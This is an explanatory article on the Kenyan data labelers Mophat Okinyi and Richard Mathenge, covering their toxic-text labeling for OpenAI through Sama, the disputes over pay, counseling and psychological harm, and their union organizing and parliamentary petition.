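# Mophat Okinyi and Richard Mathenge: Kenyan data labelers for OpenAI who became labor advocates

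## Who are Okinyi and Mathenge, and what work did they do for OpenAI?

Mophat Okinyi and Richard Mathenge are Kenyan data workers who labeled disturbing text for OpenAI, the American company that released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Data labeling means marking examples, such as texts or images, with categories that a machine-learning system can then learn to recognize. They did this work in Nairobi between late 2021 and early 2022 as employees of Sama, an outsourcing firm whose workers do tasks for other companies. OpenAI used the labels to build a filter against violent, hateful and sexually abusive text. From 2023, both men spoke publicly about the job, petitioned Kenya's parliament over it and helped found a union.

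The biography that accompanies *Data Workers Organizing*, Mathenge's 2024 documentary about Sama's workers, describes him as a Nairobi native with a degree in public relations and long experience in customer service. He applied to Sama in 2021, during the pandemic, when he was glad of any job. According to Kantrowitz's *He Helped Train ChatGPT. It Traumatized Him* (2023), Sama first had him label people, vehicles and objects in images for self-driving cars. The images came from lidar, a sensor that maps its surroundings with laser pulses. When that project ended, Sama transferred him to the OpenAI account, where he led a team.

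Okinyi was a quality analyst on that team. The main source on the project is Perrigo (2023), *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, a TIME investigation based on hundreds of pages of internal documents and anonymous interviews with four Sama employees. It describes how the most junior labelers, whom Sama called agents, read passages and assigned categories, and how more senior labelers, the quality analysts, checked their work. Checking a label required reading the passage, so quality analysts were also exposed to the material. TIME's later profile, *Mophat Okinyi* (2024), says he read and labeled thousands of passages.

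Okinyi worked on sexual content, according to the Wall Street Journal podcast *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* (2023). If he was on Mathenge's team, Mathenge presumably led the sexual-content team, which fits the categories Mathenge recalled for Kantrowitz. The podcast also features Bill Mulinya, another team leader, and Alex Kairu, who labeled violent text. Both later joined Okinyi and Mathenge in the petition to parliament.

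### The firm in the middle

Sama, formerly Samasource, had its headquarters in San Francisco and employed people in Kenya, Uganda and India to label data for clients that included Google, Meta and Microsoft. It sold this labor by the hour to companies that did not want to hire labelers themselves. Sama marketed itself as an "ethical AI" company and said it had helped lift more than 50,000 people out of poverty. According to 404 Media's *AI Is African Intelligence*, for years a large sign outside its Nairobi office read "Samasource THE SOUL OF AI".

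Sama's reputation helped it win business from OpenAI, whose spokesperson told Kantrowitz that the firm's "commitment to good practices" was one of the reasons OpenAI had hired it. A client that buys from an ethical supplier can leave the treatment of workers to that supplier, and OpenAI described its arrangement with Sama this way. It told Perrigo that Sama was responsible for managing pay and mental health provision, and that OpenAI set no productivity targets.

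OpenAI contracted with Sama and supplied the text for the workers to read. The workers had temporary contracts with a local company, which Nairobi News' *ChatGPT trainers want Parliament to probe exposure to harmful content* names as Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work, and the labelers took home a small part of it. Sama said the fee also had to cover infrastructure, supervisors and benefits. According to The Wall Street Journal, the labelers did not know at first that OpenAI was the client.

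### From snippet to filter

OpenAI's GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, learned from hundreds of billions of words of internet text and reproduced the violence, sexism and racism in it. The dataset was too large to clean by hand; Perrigo estimated that the job would take hundreds of people decades. The alternative was to have people label a much smaller sample and use those labels to train a toxicity classifier, a program that could detect hateful, violent or sexually abusive text in the rest.

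In an invented example, much milder than the real material, OpenAI's batch for the day contains a line from a football forum: "If that referee comes back to our town, someone should push him in the river." An agent on the violence team reads it and should put it in the category for threats and support for violence. "The referee slipped and fell in the river" shares most of its words but belongs in the category for neutral descriptions. A quality analyst rereads some of the agent's choices and corrects the wrong ones, and Sama returns the labeled text to OpenAI.

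OpenAI then trains the classifier on thousands of these labeled texts. For each text, the classifier computes a score between 0 and 1 for every category. When a score is far from the human label, training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to bring the score closer. After training, the classifier can score sentences that no person has labeled. It might give 0.9 for violence to "Somebody ought to shove that umpire off the pier", even though that sentence doesn't mention a referee or a river.

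If a chatbot drafts the sentence about the umpire in reply to a user, the classifier scores the draft first, and the user never sees it if the score is above a cutoff the company has chosen. Engineers can also run the same classifier over scraped web pages and remove those with high scores before they train the next model. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to Perrigo that the work of Sama's employees contributed both to a detection tool that OpenAI eventually built into ChatGPT and to the removal of toxic data from training sets.

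In August 2022, five months after Sama's last delivery, Markov, Zhang and colleagues at OpenAI published a detailed account of a classifier of this kind in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. They thank "data workers" and refer to outside vendors but don't name any, so the connection to Sama is an inference. It is a fairly good one because the paper's four levels for sexual text correspond almost one for one to the options Mathenge remembered: child sexual abuse material, erotic content, illegal content and nonsexual content.

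The paper also gives an idea of how much human labels improved detection. In one experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on about 90,000 public examples and 69,000 synthetic ones, then added 60,000 labeled samples from OpenAI's own traffic. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the detection score rose from 0.551 to 0.843 for hateful content and from 0.086 to 0.621 for self-harm. Machine-generated text could not fully replace these samples, and adding a large amount of it with automatically assigned labels made performance worse.

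Harmful text is rare in ordinary traffic, so labelers given a random sample spend most of their time on harmless text. Markov and colleagues therefore used an early version of the classifier to send labelers more of the texts that it scored as probably harmful or was most uncertain about. About 40% of the texts selected this way received at least one harmful label, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. This makes labeling more efficient, but better selection also means that labelers spend more of their day reading harmful text. It is unknown whether OpenAI chose Sama's batches this way.

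Some texts were hard to categorize. Perrigo saw a document from March 2022 in which a Sama worker asked OpenAI's researchers how to label a piece of fiction whose later part seemed to contradict its beginning. The document contains no answer. Markov and colleagues describe regular sessions with annotators to settle such borderline cases and clarify the instructions, since vague instructions lead to inconsistent labels, which make the classifier less reliable.

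Okinyi and Mathenge labeled examples for a safety component of ChatGPT, months before the product existed. The tool that OpenAI confirmed to Perrigo is a detector that scores text alongside the chatbot, and the classifier in OpenAI's paper cannot write a sentence. The common statement that the two men "trained ChatGPT" is therefore imprecise. Press accounts often describe the work differently. Kantrowitz calls it reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people judge a model's answers and developers adjust the model itself toward the answers that people prefer. OpenAI encouraged the confusion a little in its 2023 reply to the petition, which described annotation as a way to "collect human feedback and guide the models", as quoted in ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya’s ‘toxic work’ petition*.

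It is also not known how much of that component was their work. OpenAI does not disclose its outsourcing firms. Perrigo said in a Columbia Journalism Review interview, *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* (2023), that Sama was the only outsourcer he knew of that had done this work for ChatGPT.

### The contracts

OpenAI began sending text to Sama in November 2021 and sent tens of thousands of snippets over the following months. In late 2021 the two companies signed three contracts, worth about $200,000 in total, for Sama to label text about sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Sama split around three dozen workers into three teams, one for each subject. These details come from documents that Perrigo reviewed. The contracts ended early, so OpenAI did not pay the full sum. It said they were worth about $150,000 over the course of the partnership.

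The Wall Street Journal gives a higher headcount of about 50 data workers, and neither it nor Perrigo explains the difference. Perrigo may have counted the people on the three teams at one time, while the Journal may have counted everyone who ever worked on the project, or included supervisors and the staff of a related image project.

The payment figures are weak evidence of turnover or part-time work. At $12.50 an hour, $150,000 buys 12,000 hours. Divided among 36 people, that is about 333 hours each, or 37 nine-hour shifts, which is less than two months of full-time work. The project lasted between four and five months. If the rate applied to every hour, the 36 people cannot all have worked full time throughout, and both headcounts could be right if the roster changed over time. These figures are rounded, though, and a staff list from Sama would settle the question.

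### The image pilot and the early end

In February 2022 Sama began a second project for OpenAI, a pilot to collect violent and sexual images that was apparently unrelated to ChatGPT. OpenAI, which also makes image generators, would not tell Perrigo what the images were for, saying only that labeling harmful images was a necessary step in making its tools safer. According to a billing document, Sama delivered a sample of 1,400 images and OpenAI paid $787.50, or about 56 cents an image. Some of the images carried OpenAI's internal code for child sexual abuse imagery, which is illegal to possess in the United States.

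Within weeks, Sama had canceled all its work for OpenAI, including the text labeling. It delivered the last labeled text in March 2022, eight months before the contracts were due to end.

Sama and OpenAI agree that the images were the problem but disagree about who was at fault. Sama said that its agreement made no reference to illegal content, and that OpenAI sent "additional instructions" about some illegal categories only after work had begun. Sama said its East Africa team objected, and the company stopped the pilot, gave notice on the remaining projects and dismissed the people who had let the request through without proper vetting. OpenAI called it a miscommunication, saying that it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse and had told Sama so as soon as it learned of the attempt to collect them. It also said that it had not opened the files and so could not confirm what was in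 them, although it had confirmed in an earlier statement that the batch included such images. Both statements can be true only if the earlier one relied on Sama's codes for the files.

Four Sama employees said managers had given them a different reason for dropping OpenAI, which was Perrigo's investigation of Sama's work for Facebook, published by TIME on 14 February 2022 as *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop*. The timing lends their account some support. Three days later, on 17 February, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, wrote to senior colleagues: "We are going to be winding down the OpenAI work." Perrigo quotes no reason from her message, however, and a company already under attack in the press would have had a strong motive to drop a client whose requests might be illegal. The article and OpenAI's requests may well have both contributed to the decision.

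OpenAI and Sama later gave confusing accounts of their work together. OpenAI told Kantrowitz that it had asked Sama about working conditions and that Sama had then announced its departure from content moderation. But Sama did not announce that departure publicly until January 2023, almost a year after it had canceled the OpenAI contracts. Sama told a Kenyan newspaper that it "did not complete its pilot project with OpenAI", as The Standard's *Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions* reported. That description fits the image work, but it is a strange way to describe three contracts under which Sama had delivered labeled text for months.

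The work ended abruptly for the labelers. In late February, human resources staff called them to a meeting and told them that Sama no longer wanted to expose them to such content. One worker recalled replying that the job was how they fed their families. Most moved to other projects at Sama, without the monthly bonus for explicit content, and some lost their jobs. Citizen Digital's *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation* reports that, according to the 2023 petition, the workers were sent home when the contract ended. That cannot be true of all four petitioners, since Okinyi, Kairu and Mulinya stayed at Sama on other work until the end of 2022, according to The Wall Street Journal.

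### A different job from Facebook moderation

Sama had a separate contract to moderate content for Facebook, which Meta owns. Its moderators in Nairobi reviewed images and videos that users had posted, so that Facebook could remove those that broke its rules. Okinyi and Mathenge's team read text, and their decisions went into a training set rather than being used to remove posts. The Facebook contract was worth $3.9 million, about twenty times as much as the OpenAI contracts. When Sama declined to renew it in January 2023, some 200 people in Nairobi lost their jobs.

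People easily confuse the two groups because both worked for Sama in the same city and Perrigo exposed both stories. He told CJR that he learned OpenAI was a client only after he had published the first. The press, and often the workers, use "content moderator" for either job. When Sama left the field, it announced that it was ending content moderation and all work on language data together. It turned to computer vision, the labeling of images for systems such as self-driving cars, which was the kind of work Mathenge had started with. Axios' *Sama's wins and losses training AI in Africa* (2023) treats the Meta and OpenAI contracts as a single episode, after which Sama also set up an ethics guild among its staff.

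The well-known Kenyan lawsuits against Meta concern Facebook moderators, including the whistleblower Daniel Motaung. The OpenAI labelers had not sued anyone when they took their complaint to parliament in July 2023, according to Nairobi News. Sama continued to work for Meta after 2023, under a later contract for content and data annotation that lasted until 2026. allAfrica's *Sama to Cut Over 1,100 Jobs in Nairobi After Meta Contract Ends* reported that the loss of this contract led Sama to issue redundancy notices to 1,108 workers in Nairobi. The company's reported liquidation came some months later.

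## What did they say about the work, and how well is it supported?

Okinyi and Mathenge said that Sama paid their team very little to read large amounts of disturbing text, gave them too little warning and poor counseling, and left them with lasting psychological harm. They made these claims mainly in a few interviews in 2023. Payslips and contracts support much of what they said about pay. The evidence for their other claims is mostly the workers' own accounts, several of which Sama disputes.

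### The interviews

Both men spoke to Kantrowitz for a 19 May 2023 article in his newsletter, Big Technology. TheWrap also ran the article, as *He Helped Train ChatGPT*. Okinyi described his symptoms. Mathenge talked about the pay, an unqualified counselor and a team that was growing withdrawn, and he also told his story on the newsletter's podcast.

Okinyi spoke on The Wall Street Journal's 11 July podcast about the sexual abuse in the texts, his growing distance from the people around him and his attempts to get help. Mathenge did not speak on the podcast.

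The Guardian interviewed both men for *It's destroyed me completely* (Rowe, 2023), published on 2 August. Okinyi estimated how many passages he read, and said images from them came back when he was alone or about to sleep. Mathenge said Sama could recruit educated young Kenyans because they were desperate for work, and that the job was a "first, ideal job" for them. He remembered a secluded part of the office, and group calls at the end of the day when his team told each other what they had read.

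Mathenge gave the fullest account of his dealings with management in a December interview with Hendrix (2023), *Checking on the Progress of Content Moderators in Africa*. He said that directors had at one point pressed him to read the texts himself and that he had seen no need to. He later chose to read them to understand what his team was going through.

Some of Mathenge's answers in that interview are weak evidence about what the work involved, because they were short replies to leading questions. Hendrix asked whether the job included testing ChatGPT with difficult prompts, and Mathenge said yes. But the other accounts describe people labeling texts and some images, not testing a chatbot, and the project ended eight months before ChatGPT's release. Mathenge also said "Absolutely" when asked whether he knew of the image collection, but then talked about his team's distress.

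Neither man is known to have been among the four anonymous workers in Perrigo's January 2023 TIME investigation. Their organization, Techworker Community Africa, lists the article under *Recent Highlights & Global Press*, but this doesn't show that Perrigo interviewed them for it. If Okinyi was one of the four, the anonymous accounts add less support to his later interviews, which would partly repeat evidence TIME had already published.

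Karen Hao, who conducted the Journal's interviews, retold Okinyi's story in her book *Empire of AI* (2025). According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, she writes of "his sanity fraying" and reports that his brother, a writer, lost his job to AI after ChatGPT came out. The guide also says Okinyi suddenly lost his own job in March 2022, but the Journal reported that he stayed at Sama on other work until the end of that year. The guide may have confused the end of the project with the end of his employment. Hao gathered both accounts, so the book is not an independent check on the Journal's.

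### Pay

Mathenge told Kantrowitz that he and his colleagues earned about $1 an hour, and sometimes less. The summary of Big Technology Podcast's *He Helped Train ChatGPT. It Was Traumatizing* makes the narrower claim that some members of his team earned $1. Perrigo, who had seen payslips, found that workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance.

These figures are closer than they look. Three employees told Perrigo that agents, who made up most of the teams, earned a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month, plus a bonus of about $70 for the explicit content, and commission for accuracy and speed. Nine-hour shifts five days a week come to about 195 hours a month, so the basic salary works out at 87 cents an hour, or $1.23 with the bonus. If one hour of each shift was an unpaid break, the figures rise to 98 cents and $1.38 before tax.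 Mathenge may therefore have been thinking of the basic salary, but Perrigo's range is the better guide to what people took home.

Perrigo reported that agents earned $1.32 to $1.44 an hour after tax, and that only quality analysts like Okinyi could reach $2, by meeting all their targets. Sama told him that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 after tax but would not say which jobs paid near the top. For the lowest-paid workers, the two accounts differ by 14 cents an hour. Many later accounts, including Hao's book, give Sama's range, and the Journal's "$1.50 to $3.75" looks like the same range rounded. These later accounts add no new evidence, because their figures all seem to come from the company.

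Kenya has no universal minimum wage, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour at the time. Even Sama's lowest figure is slightly below that, though the comparison is a little unfair if the minimum is a pre-tax rate. Daily Maverick (2025), summarizing Hao's book, reported that the workers earned barely more than the minimum wage. Sama told The Wall Street Journal that it set pay using a recognized living-wage formula.

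The best-known comparison is between the workers' pay and the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid Sama. That fee is 6.25 times an hourly wage of $2 and about 9.5 times a wage of $1.32, so Perrigo wrote that it was between six and nine times what workers took home. OpenAI told Kantrowitz it believed it was paying its Sama contractors $12.50 an hour. It told the Journal it had not known that the workers received only a small fraction of this.

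An outsourcing firm uses the fee it bills a client to pay for supervisors, payroll taxes, benefits, premises and equipment as well as workers' wages, and it keeps what is left as profit. Sama gave Perrigo the same explanation for the difference between its fee and its wages, saying the fee paid for quality analysts and team leaders as well as labelers.

But supervision can account for only part of the gap. Suppose Sama employed one agent and one quality analyst for every billed hour, which is surely more checking than it did. At the highest pay Perrigo reported for each job, the two would take home $3.44 between them, leaving about $9 for everything else. If both earned Sama's own top figure of $3.74, about $5 would be left. It is impossible to say how much of the remainder was profit without a breakdown of Sama's costs. OpenAI's contracts set a rate payable to Sama, so OpenAI had good reason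 to expect that wages would be lower, even if it didn't know how much lower.

### Passages per shift

Okinyi told Rowe he read up to 700 passages a day. Three of Perrigo's sources said Sama expected them to read and label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama said the number was 70. The Journal reported that workers might read "hundreds" a day, which fits either of the workers' figures but not Sama's.

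In *AI will kill us/save us*, Bishop reviews Hao's book and reports that Okinyi's contract called for him to review 15,000 pieces of content a month, or roughly 700 a day over about 22 working days. The highest figure, which he gave Rowe, could therefore be a quota that he may or may not have met.

The length of the passages could explain much of the difference. The Journal reported that they were no more than two sentences long at first and grew to five or six paragraphs. Perrigo gave a range from about 100 words to well over 1,000. The table shows how much a person could read in the time available, assuming 240 words a minute, no breaks and no time spent choosing a label.

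| Passages in a nine-hour shift | Time for each passage | Words readable in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 700 (Okinyi's maximum) | 46 seconds | about 185 |
| 250 (upper figure given to Perrigo) | 2 minutes 10 seconds | about 520 |
| 150 (lower figure given to Perrigo) | 3 minutes 36 seconds | about 860 |
| 70 (Sama) | 7 minutes 43 seconds | about 1,850 |

Reading 700 passages in a shift is possible if they are a few sentences long, as they were at the start, but not if they are five or six paragraphs long. Okinyi's number may also be higher because he was a quality analyst. Analysts check labels that someone else has already chosen, so they can probably work faster than agents.

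The size of the whole project makes it unlikely that 700 passages a shift was typical. OpenAI's payments covered 12,000 hours, or about 1,330 nine-hour shifts. At 700 passages a shift, the workers would have done more than 900,000 readings. OpenAI sent only tens of thousands of passages, so they would have had to read each one at least nine times on average. At 150 to 250 a shift, the average is at least two or three readings, which is plausible if several people labeled the same text or analysts rechecked it. At Sama's figure of 70, the total is about 93,000, which is plausible even if workers read each passage only once.

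This calculation is rough, and Okinyi could still have read 700 passages on some days. Sama's figure might also be an average over a period when the passages were long, or a target that excluded the analysts' checking. The labeling software's daily logs would show which is right, if Sama or OpenAI kept them.

### Warning before the work began

The four petitioners, including Okinyi and Mathenge, said that Sama had not adequately warned them how brutal the material would be. In their petition to parliament, they also said that Sama's temporary contracts did not sufficiently describe the work, according to Truthout's *Kenyan Workers Who Trained ChatGPT Demand Govt Investigate Work Conditions*. The other two petitioners, Kairu and Mulinya, told the Journal that they had received little information about the project.

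Sama seems to have given some warning. Mathenge told Hendrix that before the work started, the human resources and counseling departments told the labelers to attend counseling sessions regularly. An employer probably wouldn't say this about ordinary office work. But the labelers couldn't have known from a general instruction to see a counselor that they would be reading descriptions of child rape. Mathenge also told Rowe that the passages became more disturbing as the project went on, so a description that was fair in November 2021 might have been badly out of date by February.

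OpenAI said it had understood that workers could opt out of any task without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit content. In their accounts, the workers don't mention anyone opting out. Sama responded to Perrigo, Rowe and the Journal about pay, counseling and the end of the project, but didn't address what it had told workers beforehand. The employment contracts and training materials would probably settle this.

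### Counseling

Sama provided counselors, and both men described meeting them. But the petition, as quoted by ITWeb Africa, said that workers "were not afforded psychosocial support" at any time during the contract. Taken literally, that conflicts with the men's interviews. Their complaint that the counseling was poor and hard to get is more credible.

Mathenge said that one counselor asked questions such as "What is your name?" and that "you could tell he was not professional". Okinyi told the Journal that after a full day of reading about sexual abuse, he would go to a session of 30 minutes or an hour where counselors would ask how his day had been or what plans he had for the future. He told Rowe that the counselors did not understand what this kind of work does to people.

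All four of Perrigo's sources said the counseling sessions were unhelpful, and that pressure to be productive made them rare. Two said they could attend only group sessions, and one said managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual ones. Sonia Kgomo, who moderated Facebook content for Sama, told Hendrix that the company provided "just a general counselor", like one at a church. She worked for the same employer on a different project, and her account closely matches theirs.

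Sama said it was "incorrect" that workers had only group sessions. It said they were entitled to individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, available at any time. It told Rowe that medical benefits also reimbursed visits to psychiatrists, and told the Journal it offered rooms for prayer and meditation. OpenAI said it had understood that Sama offered individual counseling.

Both sides could be partly right about access to counseling. A worker may be entitled to see a therapist at any hour but rarely go, if an hour away means completing 17 to 28 fewer passages toward the daily target and perhaps earning a smaller commission. The two sides disagree more directly about whether the counselors were qualified. Checking the counselors' licenses would resolve that, and appointment records would show how often workers went.

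Sama and Mathenge also disagree about what managers knew. Sama told the Journal that its leadership had been unaware of the project's psychological impact. Mathenge said he had reported the team's distress to the wellness department and to management, then gone to a director's office and warned that the team would take matters into its own hands if nothing changed. He said the managers saw this as arrogance, and Sama ended his contract while his team moved to another project.

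If Mathenge's account is accurate, at least one director knew of the danger. The reason human resources staff gave the labelers for ending the project in February 2022 also suggests that managers recognized it by then. The reason Mathenge lost his job is less clear. The OpenAI project was ending at about the same time, and Sama told Rowe that it had given employees full notice and the chance to join another project. An email or a note of Mathenge's meeting with the director would strongly support his account.

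### Psychological harm

Okinyi told Kantrowitz that repeated exposure to explicit text had given him insomnia, anxiety, depression and panic attacks. He told Rowe that after reading about rapists he began to avoid people and imagine threatening stories about those around him. He also said his wife had left him in 2022, telling him he had changed. More than a year after the project, he said he was still struggling with trauma.

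There is little doubt about what the workers read. Rowe saw sample passages that included suicide attempts, fantasies of mass shootings and racial slurs.

Other workers reported similar effects. Kairu, who labeled violent text, told the Journal that he had nightmares and became afraid of people. All four of Perrigo's sources described being mentally scarred, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read. Mathenge told Hendrix that his team was euphoric in the first week of production but detached and disturbed in the second, and that he contacted members late at night to ask what was wrong. CBS News later interviewed other Kenyan workers who said that some projects for Meta and OpenAI had caused them mental harm.

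In 2024, Sama told TIME that nobody had reported mental health problems or family breakdowns to it while the workers were employed there, and that counseling was always available. Sama didn't deny in that statement that Okinyi became ill. Its statement and Mathenge's account could also both be true, if Mathenge reported the team's general distress and Okinyi kept the details to himself. People often hide such symptoms from an employer, especially when they're on a temporary contract.

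Personal testimony is good evidence of what someone felt and when it began. Intrusive images from particular passages link the symptoms to the work much more directly than poor sleep does, which a pandemic or money trouble could also cause. But Okinyi cannot know how he would have fared without the job, and his published account rests on his own description rather than a medical record. Why a marriage ended is even harder to establish from one person's account.

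A handful of interviews also cannot show how common the harm was among the 36 to 51 people who reportedly worked on the project. Those who suffered most may have been the most likely to speak to reporters, or the least able to. A better test would have compared the labelers' mental health before and after the project with that of Sama employees who labeled street scenes in the same office. Without that comparison, it is reasonable to believe that the texts contributed substantially to Okinyi's illness, but there is no sound basis for estimating how many of his colleagues they harmed.

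In its 2023 reply to the petition, OpenAI acknowledged that this was "challenging work" and said people should do it "humanely and willingly". ITWeb Africa noted that OpenAI did not respond to the specific claims of illness. In October 2025, OpenAI told AFP that it has strict rules on workplace safety and fair compensation for subcontractors, and acts when subcontractors break them. That statement describes its current policy and is not evidence about conditions at Sama four years earlier.

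### Pride in the result

Neither man said the work should not have been done. Mathenge told Kantrowitz that he and his colleagues were "very proud" of it. Okinyi told Rowe, "I consider myself a soldier", and said it helped him to think of the users he had protected. On the Journal's podcast he said he was proud to have helped keep ChatGPT safe, but still asked himself: "Was my input worth what I received in return?" Their complaint was about the terms on which Sama and OpenAI had the work done. Because they readily credited the project for its results, their testimony is somewhat more credible.

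### How firm the claims are

The claims about pay are the best documented, because Perrigo saw the contracts and payslips. The claims of inadequate warning and psychological harm each rest on testimony from several people, and Sama has not directly rebutted either. The main disputes are over the number of passages, the quality of the counseling and what managers knew. The project's total volume suggests that the typical number of passages was well below Okinyi's figure of 700. The workers' accounts of the counseling agree closely enough to outweigh Sama's general assurances, at least until it produces records.

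## How did they turn testimony into organizing?

In 2023 Okinyi and Mathenge helped found a union to bargain with outsourcing firms. It had about 400 members within months, but there is no public report that Kenya has registered it. That year they also petitioned Kenya's parliament for an investigation and new laws. The petition does not appear in the National Assembly's list, so it probably never reached the floor. They also helped set up Techworker Community Africa (TCA), which teaches workers their rights.

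### The union

On 1 May 2023, Labour Day, more than 150 current and former workers met at the Mövenpick Hotel in Nairobi and voted to register a union for content moderators. TIME reported that they had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT through outsourcing firms. Nation's *Facebook, Youtube and TikTok content moderators in Kenya form labour union* gives the attendance as 200 and also mentions YouTube. It says the participants came from Sama and Majorel, another outsourcing firm, and covered 14 African languages.

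The vote revived an earlier attempt to organize. In 2019 Daniel Motaung, a Facebook moderator at Sama, and more than 100 colleagues formed a group called the Alliance to negotiate over pay and mental health care. Sama fired him and he left Kenya, according to Foxglove's *Looking back at the Nairobi content moderation summit* (2023). Foxglove, a British legal non-profit that supports the moderators' lawsuits, and Superrr Lab, a German non-profit, paid for the 2023 meeting. The Alliance shows that workers in Nairobi had wanted a union years earlier, which counters the possible criticism that foreign campaigners created the union.

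Most of the people in the room had probably never worked for OpenAI, since Sama's OpenAI project employed about 50 people at most, who can't have been much more than a third of those present. Mathenge spoke for the project's workers as an organizer, and said that people like him had been "treated as different and less than moderators". The union's name mentions only moderators, but from the start he wanted it to represent data labelers too.

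Okinyi's role at the founding is less clear. TIME's 2024 profile says he helped start the union and had since become its chairperson. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Can African Unions Beat Big Tech* credits a committee of six former employees with organizing the vote, but names only its secretary, the former TikTok moderator James Oyange. Sundance Collab's *Richard Mathenge*, a 2026 profile, calls Mathenge a founder and the union's "Admin".

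The union's membership grew quickly and then seems to have stalled. In October 2023, organizers told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that it had about 400 members, according to BusinessLIVE's *African content moderators push Big Tech on rights in union move* (2023). Eleven months later, TIME reported "more than 400". Both numbers seem to come from the union, and outsiders can't easily check them because some members joined in secret.

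Mathenge explained the secrecy to BusinessLIVE by saying that jobs are scarce and many members support a family. (The same article says he worked for Majorel, which conflicts with every other account of his career.) Members from Nigeria, Ghana, Uganda, Ethiopia and South Africa may have had more to lose. The Facebook moderator Kauna Malgwi spoke of threats to people's immigration status in the organizers' press release, which is reproduced in Africa Solutions Media Hub's *Workers at Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT to register first African content moderators* (2023).

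Oyange's experience suggests that the fear was reasonable. He told Nonprofit Quarterly that in 2023 he passed an interview with an enthusiastic recruiter and then heard nothing. He said contacts at the company later told him that his name was too closely associated with workers' rights. This is his account of a private conversation, but other workers who heard it would have had good reason to hide their membership.

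### Waiting for registration

In their press release, the organizers called the vote the "first formal step" toward a union. Under Kenya's *Labour Relations Act* (2007), a union's founders first need a promoter's certificate, which allows them to recruit members, and then apply to the Registrar of Trade Unions. About a year after the vote, Oyange said the committee had submitted its promoter's certificate and drafted a constitution, but had not heard back from the ministry.

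A union in Kenya gets most of its legal power from registration. A registered union can sue and own property in its own name. If a simple majority of an employer's eligible staff belong to the union, the employer must recognize it and negotiate with it over pay and conditions.

Registration also gives a union a reliable income, because it can ask the government to order employers to collect its dues. EY (2025) describes one such order, for a union of security guards. Any employer with more than five members on its staff must deduct 250 shillings from each member's wages and send the money to the union within ten days. Employers who ignore these orders risk a fine of up to 40,000 shillings.

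Without registration, the moderators' union can still campaign, advise its members and speak to the press, but it can't force an outsourcing firm to bargain, and it has to raise its own money. Sama told BusinessLIVE that it had "applauded" the news of the union and would "happily engage" with such a group, though the union had no legal right to hold Sama to that promise.

Even a registered union of this size would have struggled to win recognition. According to Rowe, Sama had more than 3,500 Kenyan workers in 2023. If all 400 members had worked there, they would have made up about 11% of that workforce, but they were spread over several companies and many had already lost their jobs. The union would have needed to recruit far more current employees, who had the most reason to be afraid.

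TIME's September 2024 profile, the last dated report on registration, says Okinyi was still guiding the union through Kenya's "slow bureaucracy". The union was probably still unregistered in late 2026, since its leaders would almost certainly have announced its registration. The registrar's records would show whether it was registered.

Other union founders have taken the registrar to court over similar problems. In *Osimbo v Registrar of Trade Unions & another* (2025), the petitioner asked the Employment and Labour Relations Court to order the registrar to issue a certificate to a union for the staff of two public institutions, arguing that the registrar's decision had denied those workers representation. The moderators' union is not known to have tried this.

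Okinyi has also worked through unions that already have legal standing. In an interview published as CERECK's *AI, digital colonialism & social mobilization in Africa* (2024), he said he was organizing with the Communication Workers Union of Kenya and UNI Global Union, an international federation. An established union could in principle recruit data workers and bargain for them without waiting for a new union to be registered.

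### The petition to parliament

In July 2023, two months after the vote, Okinyi, Mathenge, Alex Kairu and Bill Mulinya petitioned the National Assembly on behalf of the OpenAI team. A union negotiates with one employer at a time, whereas parliament could change the rules for all of them. According to Citizen Digital, the four asked parliament to:

- investigate working conditions at Sama and at other firms in Kenya that do content moderation and AI work for companies such as Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI;
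- examine whether the Ministry of Labour had protected young Kenyans in these jobs;
- withdraw the licenses of companies that contribute to exploitation;
- regulate the outsourcing of harmful technology work, and amend the Employment Act to protect outsourced workers;
- make exposure to harmful content an occupational hazard under the law on workplace health.

The last request was perhaps the most practical. Employers already have a general duty to keep workplaces safe, and naming harmful text and images as a hazard would make it harder for them to treat the psychological risk as a private matter between a worker and a counselor.

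Kenya's *Petitions to Parliament (Procedure) Act, 2012* sets out how a petition proceeds. The petitioners submit it to the clerk, who has seven days to check that it meets the formal requirements. If it does, the clerk forwards it to the Speaker. The Speaker or a member then presents it to the House, which normally refers it to the Public Petitions Committee. The committee investigates and tables a report. Its recommendations don't change the law by themselves, so amending the Employment Act would still take a bill.

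Kenya's National Assembly can take years to act on a petition. On 15 August 2023, about a month after the ChatGPT workers filed their petition, the Speaker presented one from a businessman who wanted TikTok banned. The committee's report was due that November, but the committee didn't table it until September 2024, and the House adopted it in February 2026. These dates come from the Assembly's *Petitions Tracker 2026* (2026), which lists the petitions presented since late 2022.

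The tracker's 118 entries run to 20 August 2026, and none is from the ChatGPT workers or concerns OpenAI or Sama. *Public Petitions*, a separate list by the parliamentary monitoring group Mzalendo, also has no such entry for the summer of 2023. In May 2024 The Standard mentioned the petition without reporting any outcome. Most likely, nobody ever presented the petition to the House, and there is no sign that a committee investigated.

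The tracker's 2023 petitions run up to number 82, but more than two dozen numbers are missing, including 37, 38, 39 and 42. Numbers 36 and 40 reached the House in late June and early August respectively, so the workers' petition, filed in July, could easily have been one of those missing. If so, it received a number but stalled between the clerk's office and the House floor.

Why the petition would have stopped is unclear. The clerk may have found a formal defect. Mzalendo's *How to Draft a Simple Petition to Parliament* also warns that parliament can't consider matters that are before the courts. The OpenAI team had not sued anyone, but their petition asked for an investigation of Sama and of Meta's other contractors. Facebook moderators were already suing Meta and Sama. A letter from the clerk to the petitioners would show whether that litigation was the reason.

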